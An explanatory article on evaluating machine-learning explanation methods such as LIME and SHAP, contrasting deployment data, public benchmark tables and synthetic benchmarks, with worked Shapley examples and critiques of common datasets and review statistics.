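# Evaluating Explanation Methods on Real-World, Public Benchmark and Synthetic Data

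## What does it mean to test an explanation on real-world data?

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, usually after the model has been trained. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced such methods. Evaluating a method means finding out whether its explanations are accurate and whether they help people. Researchers have mostly done this on simplified tasks, using data they generated themselves or took from public archives.

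*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how an online retailer checks for payment fraud. A model gives every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score under 500, about 82% of them, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Human analysts review the rest. An analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's IP address, the device and the card's history. Below these details there may be a list of six features, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. The analyst approves the payment, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague.

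The list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. It is also heavily edited. In an earlier experiment on the same system, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*) showed the analysts only the six largest of the model's 111 feature contributions, with the feature names put into ordinary words and times converted from seconds to days.

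### Where the numbers come from

One widely used attribution method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some components switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's illustration a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

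$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the original model $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features. If $f$ is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear account to find, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started instead from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The contribution of feature $i$ is

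$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in that expected output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front averages this change over every order in which the features could be added.

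Take an invented fraud model with two features. The score is 300, plus 0.2 for every dollar spent, plus 100 if the shipping address is new. Suppose that the average purchase is $200, that a quarter of purchases go to a new address, and that the two features are independent. Before anything is known about a payment, the expected score is 300 + 40 + 25 = 365. A $700 purchase to a new address scores 300 + 140 + 100 = 540. The two intermediate values are:

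- amount known, address unknown: 300 + 140 + 25 = 465
- address known, amount unknown: 300 + 40 + 100 = 440

Two features can join in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. If the amount joins first, the expected score rises from 365 to 465. If it joins second, the score rises from 440 to 540. The rise is 100 either way, so the amount's contribution is ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100. The same calculation gives 75 for the address, and the two contributions add up to 175, the gap between 365 and 540. In an additive model with independent features, the formula reduces to the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which gives 0.2 × (700 − 200) for the amount and 100 × (1 − 0.25) for the address. When features interact, the change depends on the order, so the contribution is an average of different changes. With 111 features, there are more than 10³³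 groups to consider for each feature, so software has to approximate the ‌contributions or exploit the structure of the model.

The result depends on what the payment is compared with, as well as on the payment itself. Additive attributions, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines them, sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, typically the average output. Suppose the reference changes from all of the retailer's traffic to only the payments under review, which average $600 and go to new addresses 60% of the time. The expected score becomes 480, and the same purchase now gets 20 points for its amount and 40 for its address. The amount, previously the main reason for the score, now contributes less than the address, although neither the model nor the payment has changed.

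Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's credit never falls when its effect on the model stays the same or grows in every setting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of $v$ open and that this choice has consequences. The choice is especially awkward when features are correlated. The theorem alone therefore can't validate the attributions an analyst sees. They have to be tested, which first requires deciding what to test them for.

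### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed; some papers call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect, whether or not it is faithful. Utility is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a task, compared with having the model's output alone. Papers use these terms differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework with examples from medical imaging, makes a similar three-way distinction, but its usefulness component includes whether an explanation of a breast-density rating focuses on dense tissue. Under the definitions here, that criterion is closer to plausibility, because meeting it does not show that the explanation helps a radiologist read mammograms better.

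An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack the others. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a case in which the explanation was faithful but not plausible. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and LIME highlighted the snow. Snow is not a plausible reason to call an animal a wolf, but the explanation described the model correctly. It also helped people decide whether to rely on the model. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The same explanation would not help someone who only has to name the animal in the photograph.

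The same case shows why inspecting an explanation settles so little. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation may look unreasonable because the model is faulty or because the explanation method is, and inspection cannot show which. Experts naturally confuse the two. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of software that marks arousals in sleep recordings, one participant was asked how to improve the version with explanations. The participant wanted the AI to prioritize rises in brainwave frequency, in line with professional guidelines, which would be a change to the model rather than to the explanations.

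An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of systems that pair a model with a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator's sentences resemble good reasons, but nothing guarantees that they are linked to the model's computation. If they are equally convincing for right and wrong outputs, they also don't help a reader decide which outputs to overrule. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

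They also construct an example of an explanation that is useful without being faithful or plausible. A fictional system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output, but it picks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning, yet users perform better with them because highlighted commas are implausible reasons and make users suspicious of the wrong outputs.

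Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Faithfulness must then be tested indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that indirect tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. To ask whether the fraud analyst's list works, one has to specify which of the three qualities is meant and, for utility, which job the list is meant to help with.

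### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of tests, which has three levels based on who takes part and how close the task is to the real one. Researchers have tested LIME at all three levels, so it illustrates the differences.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed score as a proxy for the outcome that matters. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features the model had relied on. LIME consistently recovered more than 90% of these features. Such tests are inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or proxy. They also accept these tests when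 a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, perform a simplified task. A common one is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. Both were trained on a public collection of newsgroup posts, but the second was trained after the removal of many features that would not generalise. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages gathered separately (57.3% against 69.0%), so a choice based on test accuracy alone would have been wrong. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who knew something about religion but little about machine learning, saw explanations of at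 most six words for each of six documents. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages.

An application-grounded evaluation has domain experts do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples are doctors making diagnoses and a homework-hint system judged by students' later test results. They also include evaluations in which experts do a shorter or partial version of their job. In the fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues, which is also application-grounded, professional analysts decided on payments while viewing LIME's list, and the researchers measured the accuracy and speed of their decisions.

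The three levels are meant to inform one another. A computed score should be a guide to performance in real settings, and a simplified task should preserve what is essential in the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed which proxies suit which applications as an open problem, so a good result at a less realistic level does not automatically carry over to a more realistic one.

### What has to be real

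The data, the model and the measure of success can be artificial, as can the people and the task. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) asked for three elements in a complete evaluation: a real policy problem with a well-defined goal, real data, and a well-defined study with real users. By 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues had four requirements on their list.

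The task must be one that people will perform where the system will be used, and the metric must measure what the organisation wants to achieve. The 2020 paper cites a mental health outreach programme with enough staff to reach only 200 people at a time. The programme needs to know how many of the top 200 names on the model's list are right, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide for a retailer, which loses more on some wrongly judged payments than on others.

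The data must come from the deployment setting, with its messy records and, in some systems, thousands of features. The users must be the people who do the job, because they have the expertise to use an explanation and their unaided performance is the baseline any new system has to beat.

The fourth requirement, sound inference, is easy to underrate. It covers sample size, suitable hypotheses and analysis, and most importantly a comparison that isolates what the explanation adds. In one study that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, five anaesthesiologists assessed the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, first on their own judgement and then with both a model's prediction and its explanation. No group saw the prediction alone, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction. A study designed this way cannot show whether explanations are useful, even if everything else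 in it is authentic.

The model should also be on this list. Experimenters who train a model for a test can restrict it, as in the test with ten features, or deliberately make it flawed, as in the wolf example. Jesus and colleagues were not allowed to alter the production model they used, so they could only test methods that explain a finished model from outside.

Studies commonly meet some of these conditions and miss others. Amarasinghe and colleagues found in 2020 that the few papers with practical elements consistently lacked at least one. Two had real problems with clear goals and real data, but no real users. Another, on property valuation, had real data and a large group of real users, without making clear what decision the valuations served. The experiments described so far are just as mixed:

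| Experiment | Data | Model | People and task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, product reviews | Public benchmark | Limited to ten features per prediction | None | Share of known features recovered |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves and huskies | Hand-picked photographs | Made faulty on purpose | Graduate students judge whether to trust the model | Number who trust it |
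| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Public benchmark, plus new web pages | Trained for the experiment | Crowd workers choose between two classifiers | Share of correct choices |
| Jesus and colleagues, fraud | Deployment data, resampled | In production | Professional analysts accept or decline payments | Accuracy, error rates and time |

The data in the last row are called "resampled" because the researchers selected real payments so that half were fraudulent, while the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments was 15%.

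### Three kinds of data

Synthetic data come from a rule that the experimenter knows, so they supply a ground-truth explanation against which to score the method. Some tests instead use real data to which researchers have added a feature that makes the scoring possible. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which the researchers wrote a caption into the corner of real photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and controlled how often the caption was wrong. A model trained on pictures with reliable captions will rely heavily on the caption, so a faithful attribution should point there.

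Public benchmark data originally came from the world, but researchers have since cleaned them, frozen them and reused them many times. The data still contain incidental patterns from how they were collected. In the newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the word "Posting", a piece of header text, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. A classifier can exploit this pattern, which is specific to one archive, as long as its test examples come from the same archive.

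Deployment data are the data a working system receives, with that system's features, base rate and errors, and they change over time. They are the most realistic of the three kinds, but the only one for which the correct explanations are unknown. The retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but nobody ever learns which six features a correct explanation of a given payment would have listed. A researcher can therefore measure whether the analysts make better decisions, or compute an indirect score for faithfulness, but can't check whether the explanation itself is correct.

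## Why do explanation benchmarks rely on public tables and synthetic data?

Tables dominate some parts of explanation research but not the field as a whole. Among the 312 method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the most common inputs were images, text and tables. Three-quarters of the papers explained neural networks, and most of the heatmaps, which colour an input by the importance of its parts, were for images. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, later collected 362 publications that propose computed metrics for explanations. They did not sort the metrics by data format, because most work with any format, so the larger review does not show which format researchers favour.

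*Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes research on visual tools for explaining models for concentrating on images, although most datasets in everyday use are tables. Its evidence is that, of 542 papers in a survey of such tools, 345 dealt mainly with neural networks and 114 with ensembles, which combine many simple models and often do better than neural networks on tables. This evidence is indirect because it counts types of model, and neural networks also process text and tables.

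Among benchmarks, the shared collections of data and scores for comparing methods, *OpenXAI* (2022) and *BEExAI* (2024) started with tables, while *EXACT* (2024) started with images and planned to add tables and text. The complaint that researchers neglect tables may therefore hold for work on neural networks, but it is wrong for benchmarks about loans, health or criminal records. Counting datasets by format doesn't show where the data came from, since a bank's live records and a fifty-year-old teaching dataset are both tables.

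### Reasons for the choice

Real data come without correct explanations, so a researcher who wants to mark an explanation right or wrong has to build the correct one into the data. This is why much of the synthetic data is used. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from their 362 sources into 41 groups. Only two of these groups require knowing the correct explanation in advance: comparison with a ground-truth dataset, which has 119 references, more than any other group, and comparison with a transparent model, which has 12.

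The 119 references include datasets in which people, rather than a generating rule, supplied the right answer, for instance by marking the relevant part of a photograph. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that scores based on these answers tend to measure plausibility. In the wolf and husky example, an annotator would outline the animal, but the classifier had used the snow, so a faithful explanation would score low.

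The most basic attraction of public tables is that anyone can download them. Ground truth doesn't explain their popularity, because a public table has no more of it than a bank's own records do, unless a researcher plants a feature in the table or fits a transparent model to it.

Hospitals and companies usually can't publish their records. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) reports that many datasets in the studies it reviews are private because of medical secrecy, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Medicine also lacks a large common image database, so each group spends time gathering its own. Retailers have another reason for caution, because publishing the signals that raise a fraud score would help fraudsters. Researchers who do get access to such data can run a more realistic test, but few others can repeat it.

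Small tables also make exact computation possible. The Shapley formula covers every subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Suppose that the software estimates the model's expected output for each subset by averaging over 100 reference cases, and that the model takes a microsecond per case. The cost of one exact explanation is then:

| Number of features | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
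| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | under 2 minutes |
| 23 | about 8.4 million | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | out of reach of any computer |

A tester who has the exact Shapley values can tell whether the software approximates them badly or the values themselves explain the model poorly. With 1,000 features and an arbitrary model, a bad result could come from either fault. *OpenXAI* gives a similar reason for its choice of data, saying that its developers wanted answers on simple tables with few features before moving to images and text.

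Named columns are also easy to show to people, since almost anyone can form a view on whether savings should count in a loan decision. Specialised data require participants with relevant knowledge. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because their participants lacked such knowledge, as when people without medical training judge predictions of breast cancer. But participants who already have opinions about savings and loans may rate how sensible the explanation sounds, which is plausibility again.

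Researchers also reuse public tables out of habit, which has the benefit of making results easier to compare. The appendix to *OpenXAI* describes its datasets as very popular in research on explanations and fairness. If two papers use the same table, model and metric, a difference between their results probably comes from the explanation methods. Shared data are especially useful because, as Dembinsky and colleagues observe, few metrics have a threshold for a good explanation. A faithfulness score of 0.6, for example, is hard to interpret without another method's score on the same cases.

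The drawback of reusing public tables is that each use of a dataset gives later researchers a reason to use it again. *BEExAI* draws on two existing collections of public tables, one of which contains 72 classification tasks. It also supplies ready-made models and attributions for a few datasets, including Boston Housing, which describes 506 districts around Boston in the 1970 census. The widely used software library scikit-learn had already removed Boston Housing in 2022 because one column encodes an assumption that racial segregation raises house prices.

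Finally, experts are expensive and hard to recruit. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found several evaluations with only two or three domain experts, and many that relied on college students. Computed scores are fast and don't require experts. Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work noting that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. A researcher with a public table and a computed score can test all of them without recruiting anyone.

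*OpenXAI* also gives a reason beyond convenience for testing on tables. People most often demand explanations for decisions about loans, medical treatment and reoffending, and the data for those decisions are mostly tabular. This is a sound argument for using tables in general, but whether it justifies the particular tables researchers use depends on how well they represent those decisions.

### Four much-used tables

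The Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and HELOC datasets recur throughout this literature. All four contain data about real people and are small compared with the data in a working system.

| Dataset | Where the records come from | Rows | Features | What a model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census survey, 1994 | 48,842 | 14 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida; defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 | 7,214 | Varies; often a dozen or fewer | Whether a defendant is charged with a new offence within two years |
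| German Credit | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | 20 | Whether a borrower repays |
| HELOC | US applications for home-equity credit lines, released for a 2018 contest | 10,459 | 23 | Whether a borrower falls at least 90 days behind within two years |

Adult is the dataset furthest from any real decision. Its label is a survey answer, and no institution has to guess whether a person with a known job and known working hours earns more than $50,000. The threshold is also dated, since $50,000 in 1994 would be more than $100,000 now. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) showed in *Retiring Adult* that it was a peculiar choice even then. It was at about the 76th percentile of income overall but near the 89th for women, so few women in the data are above it. One of the 14 features is a survey weight, which estimates how many members of the population a row represents and is not a characteristic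 of the person. A model can pick up a pattern in the weight, and a faithful attribution will then list it among the reasons for a person's predicted income.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the tool's scores through a public records request, matched them with criminal records and published the result in 2016 as part of an investigation into racial bias. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. A more basic problem is that the reoffending label records charges rather than crimes, so it depends partly on whom the police arrest.

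Courts still make decisions of this kind, so COMPAS is much closer to current practice than Adult. But the original tool uses a 137-item questionnaire, and the public file does not contain the answers. Researchers therefore train a new model on the defendant's age, prior offences and a few other columns. Their explanations describe this new model, whose output no judge has seen.

German Credit records real lending decisions, but a bank made them half a century ago, in Deutschmarks. Of the 1,000 loans in the file, 300 are bad, a far higher share than the bank actually had, because whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, checked older German sources and found serious errors in the description that accompanies the standard version. According to that description, 963 of the 1,000 borrowers were foreign workers, but the two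 codes were swapped and the true number is 37. Many fairness studies also read the borrower's sex from a column that can't reliably identify it, because single men and most women share a code.

Mistakes like these do more damage in a test of explanations than in a test of predictions. Column names don't affect how well a model predicts, but they make up a large part of an explanation. With the faulty description, a person would read "foreign worker" as a reason for a decision about someone who was not one, even though the attribution was computed correctly.

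HELOC is the closest of the four to present-day lending. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, anonymised the records and released them for a contest in explainable machine learning. The features are the kind that lenders still take from credit reports, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. Just over half of the applicants are labelled "bad", too many for a lender to stay in business, so the dataset does not reflect a normal base rate.

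Two other properties of HELOC complicate explanations. First, it codes missing information as −7, −8 and −9, and 588 rows contain only −9. Software that reads these codes as ordinary numbers will treat "no record" as a very recent missed payment. Second, one of the 23 columns is a summary risk score from outside the file. An attribution that ranks this column first may be faithful, but it explains the applicant's high risk only by pointing to another score, so the applicant still doesn't know what to change.

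Researchers have good reason to doubt a method that fails on these tables, but success is harder to interpret. The fraud model in the first section had 111 features, almost five times as many as HELOC, and received new payments every day. None of the four tables has a stream of new cases or staff who act on the output.

### How often people take part

Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of the 312 papers introducing a method (about 69) included a user study, and that 23% of those studies (about 16, or 5% of all the papers) involved domain experts. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% reported some quantitative evaluation. The share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the years, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

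Suh and colleagues found a figure about thirty times lower. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research literature, and concluded that only 128 of them, or 0.7%, had validated their explanations with people.

The two teams selected papers differently. Nauta and colleagues took papers from twelve leading conferences with "explain", "interpret" or a related word in the title. They discarded the irrelevant ones and read the main text of the rest, so they would notice a user study even if the abstract didn't mention it. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that passed a second keyword search, which required the title or abstract to contain a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Of the 253 papers that passed, 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation,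 and 128 had one.

The second search must have missed many studies. Its list of words did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would have been excluded, as would one reporting that "twelve radiologists assessed the explanations". In other reviews, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 qualifying user studies in healthcare alone, and Nauta and colleagues found about 69 at twelve mostly technical conferences. The three searches only partly overlap, but a total of 128 for every field and venue is implausibly low.

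Suh and colleagues concede that their criteria are imprecise and argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate only to 7%. That is a fair reply, but the size of the error is unknown because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Some of those papers may not need a user study. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover a natural mechanism that other scientists can check directly, although they expect such cases to be a small minority. Their data support a narrower claim than their title: very few papers on explainable AI advertise a human evaluation in the title or abstract, and barely half of those that appear to do so actually include one. Of the 128 papers that include a human evaluation, 13 do not report how many people took part.

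The 22% figure is more reliable for the papers it covers, but the review ends in 2020 and leaves out the specialist conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are probably more common. It also counts only the tests in the paper that introduced a method. Other researchers have since tested LIME and SHAP many more times, including in the fraud experiment with professional analysts.

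*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats an older, lower figure, that only 5% of 381 papers looked closely at evaluation. Nauta and colleagues trace this figure to a 2018 survey. It refers to evaluation of any kind, so it is not a rate of user studies. The 2026 paper also cites a more recent review in which 97% of the papers presented explanations as serving users, although most had not run a user study.

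## How do synthetic benchmarks score explanations, and what can they show?

A synthetic benchmark provides the correct explanations that deployment data lack. The experimenter chooses a rule that turns features into labels, draws artificial cases from a known distribution and trains a model on them. An explanation method then explains the model's outputs on new cases, and a program compares each explanation with the ground truth.

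Suppose a dataset has ten features and the label is 3x₁ + x₂, so the other eight are noise. A method gets full marks for a case if it ranks x₁ and x₂ highest, and half marks if its top two are x₁ and x₇. Stricter scores also compare the order of the features, or the signs or sizes of their attributions.

Scoring is simple once there is a ground-truth explanation, but the rule used to generate the labels doesn't always provide one. The model may have learned something other than that rule. Even if it has learned the rule exactly, there can be more than one defensible way to measure how much each feature contributed.

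### Calculating the true Shapley values

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) takes the Shapley value as the correct answer. Computing it requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known. Estimating this from a real table requires many rows that share the known values, but most combinations of features have few such rows or none.

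The software library XAI-Bench draws features from distributions with known formulas, so the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones can be calculated. For example, if two features follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, then given x₂ = a, x₁ is normally distributed with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². A program can fill in the unknown features from this distribution, run the trained model on the results and average its outputs. The score is the correlation between a method's attributions and the Shapley values calculated from these averages.

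Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on a non-linear rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. The table gives scores for six methods and for random numbers. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for features that depend on one another, and MAPLE, L2X and breakDown are other attribution methods. The last column compares the attributions with the effect of removing each feature on its own.

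| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Correlation with effect of removing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 |

Correlation between features lowered most methods' scores. When the rule was linear and the features were independent, most methods scored above 0.9 on the one-feature removal test, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. SHAP did worse than SHAPR because it treats the features as independent.

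A high score in the middle column shows only that a method estimates Shapley values well. L2X instead looks for features that carry information about the label, so its score of about zero is not necessarily a fault. The choice of score can also change which method looks better. Liu and colleagues built an artificial copy of a public table of wine measurements, keeping the correlations between its 11 features, and explained a decision tree trained on it. SHAPR's attributions had a correlation of 0.945 with the true Shapley values. But when methods were scored by removing the highest-ranked features and retraining the model, SHAPR did worse than random numbers, with 0.549 against 0.698. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated. A retrained model can make up for a missing feature by using another that carries the same information.

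The wine copy is an attempt to make synthetic data more realistic, and it resembled the original table fairly well by the measures Liu and colleagues used. But they concede there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real data. A copy made from correlations and normal distributions will lose many irregularities of real records, such as the special codes for missing information in HELOC.

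### A feature that the model needs but the label does not

Suppose a model has to predict the weight of a parcel's contents, y = s, from the total weight, x₁ = s + d, and the weight of the empty box, x₂ = d. If s and d are independent, so that heavy goods are no more likely than light ones to come in heavy boxes, x₂ is uncorrelated with y. The model still needs x₂ to predict y exactly, because y = x₁ − x₂. Without x₂, it could not tell a heavy item in a light box from a light item in a heavy box. If s and d are also normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the variance in y would remain unexplained.

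Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label on its own, but it lets a model remove noise from another feature.

Suppose all the weights are measured as differences from their averages, so that zero means average. A parcel with s = 1 and d = 2 then has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the model's output is 1. Relative to a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2. The −2 is a mistake if the ground truth consists of the features associated with the label, because the weight of the box gives no information about the contents, but it is correct if the ground truth is what the model used.

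Shapley values don't give a single answer, because they depend on how the calculation treats features that are not yet known. If it ignores the correlation between x₁ and x₂, they again get 3 and −2. If it takes the correlation into account, the expected output is 0 before anything is known, 1.5 if only x₁ is known, 0 if only x₂ is known and 1 when both are. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known gives x₁ a value of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 1.25 and x₂ a value of ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

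XAI-Bench can calculate either version. Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues call the version that ignores correlation "true to the model" and the other "true to the data". They recommend the "true to the model" version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the "true to the data" version for studying which features of RNA sequences account for the response to a drug. Values that take correlation into account can assign importance to features the model doesn't use, which would mislead a rejected borrower.

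Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) based *XAI-TRIS* on association with the label. Its 64 × 64 grey images each contain a T-shaped block of pixels, an L-shaped one, or both, on a noisy background. In the easiest task, the model must tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. In another, the shapes' positions and rotations vary between images. The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. In tasks with fixed positions, it also includes the pixels where a shape could have been, because an empty corner is informative too.

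The difficulty of the tasks depends on the background, which can be independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels vary together. A model can then use a pixel just outside the shape to subtract the noise from a pixel inside it, much as the parcel model subtracts the box. Clark and colleagues count any credit for the outside pixel as an error. They tested sixteen explanation methods, and in most cases the scores were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise.

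They also scored four procedures that produce a heatmap without using the model, including the Laplace filter, a standard way to find edges in a picture. With smoothed backgrounds, the filter scored better than nearly all the explanation methods, both when the shapes moved and in a task that depended on the combination of the two shapes. Poor classification by the neural networks does not explain this result, because their average accuracy on these tasks was at least 99.5%.

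This result looks bad for the explanation methods, but it also shows that a method can score well without being faithful to the model. The edge filter doesn't use the model at all. It scores well because a blurred background has few edges, so the shape stands out. The explanation methods may have scored badly because they were inaccurate, or because they accurately showed that the networks used the background. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

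The association criterion is also difficult to apply consistently. In the task that combines two shapes, each shape is either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match. A pixel in the T is therefore bright equally often in both classes. On its own, it is no more associated with the label than the weight of the box is. Clark and colleagues count the pixel as important because the labeling rule includes it, but a suppressor is also informative in combination with other features.

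They chose this criterion because people who use explanations often expect to see features that are truly related to the outcome. A doctor looking for signs of disease does expect this. Faithfulness, however, concerns what the model computed. An explanation of the parcel model that left out the box would be unfaithful, and an engineer who relied on it might disconnect the sensor that weighs the boxes.

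### When the model has not learned the rule

The main objection to synthetic benchmarks is that a trained model may not follow the rule that produced its labels. *OpenXAI* attributes this point to a 2021 paper by Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer on explaining graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and links. It gives the example of a label that depends only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model may rely on C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then fail the test.

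Besides lowering a faithful method's score, a mismatch between the rule and the model can raise the score of an unfaithful one. An explanation that names A and B would pass, although the model uses neither.

For the later benchmark XAI-Units, for example, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. They explained the classifiers' outputs with DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT put 94% of its attribution inside the shapes. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 52%. As with the wolves and the snow, the lower figure need not mean that the method failed, because the classifiers had learned to use the background.

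*OpenXAI* designs its data to prevent the mismatch. Its generator produces ten well-separated clusters of cases, and each case has 20 features. Within a cluster the features are independent, so no feature can serve as a proxy for another. Each cluster has its own rule, which uses about a quarter of the features, and those features are the ground truth for every case in the cluster. *OpenXAI* includes a proof that the most accurate possible model must rely on them. According to the proof, if a model relied on the wrong features, one could build a more accurate model that used the right ones.

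The proof covers only the best possible model. The two models trained on the data had accuracies of 82% and 90%, and Lee and colleagues note that imperfect models aren't guaranteed to follow the rule. The 82% model was a logistic regression, which has a single coefficient for each feature and so can't follow ten different rules.

Each cluster is centred on its own axis, six units from the origin, so a high value of one feature identifies which cluster a case belongs to. A model needs that feature to apply the right rule, even if the rule leaves it out. A method that measures the effect of removing the feature will rightly give it credit, but that credit may count as an error against the ground truth.

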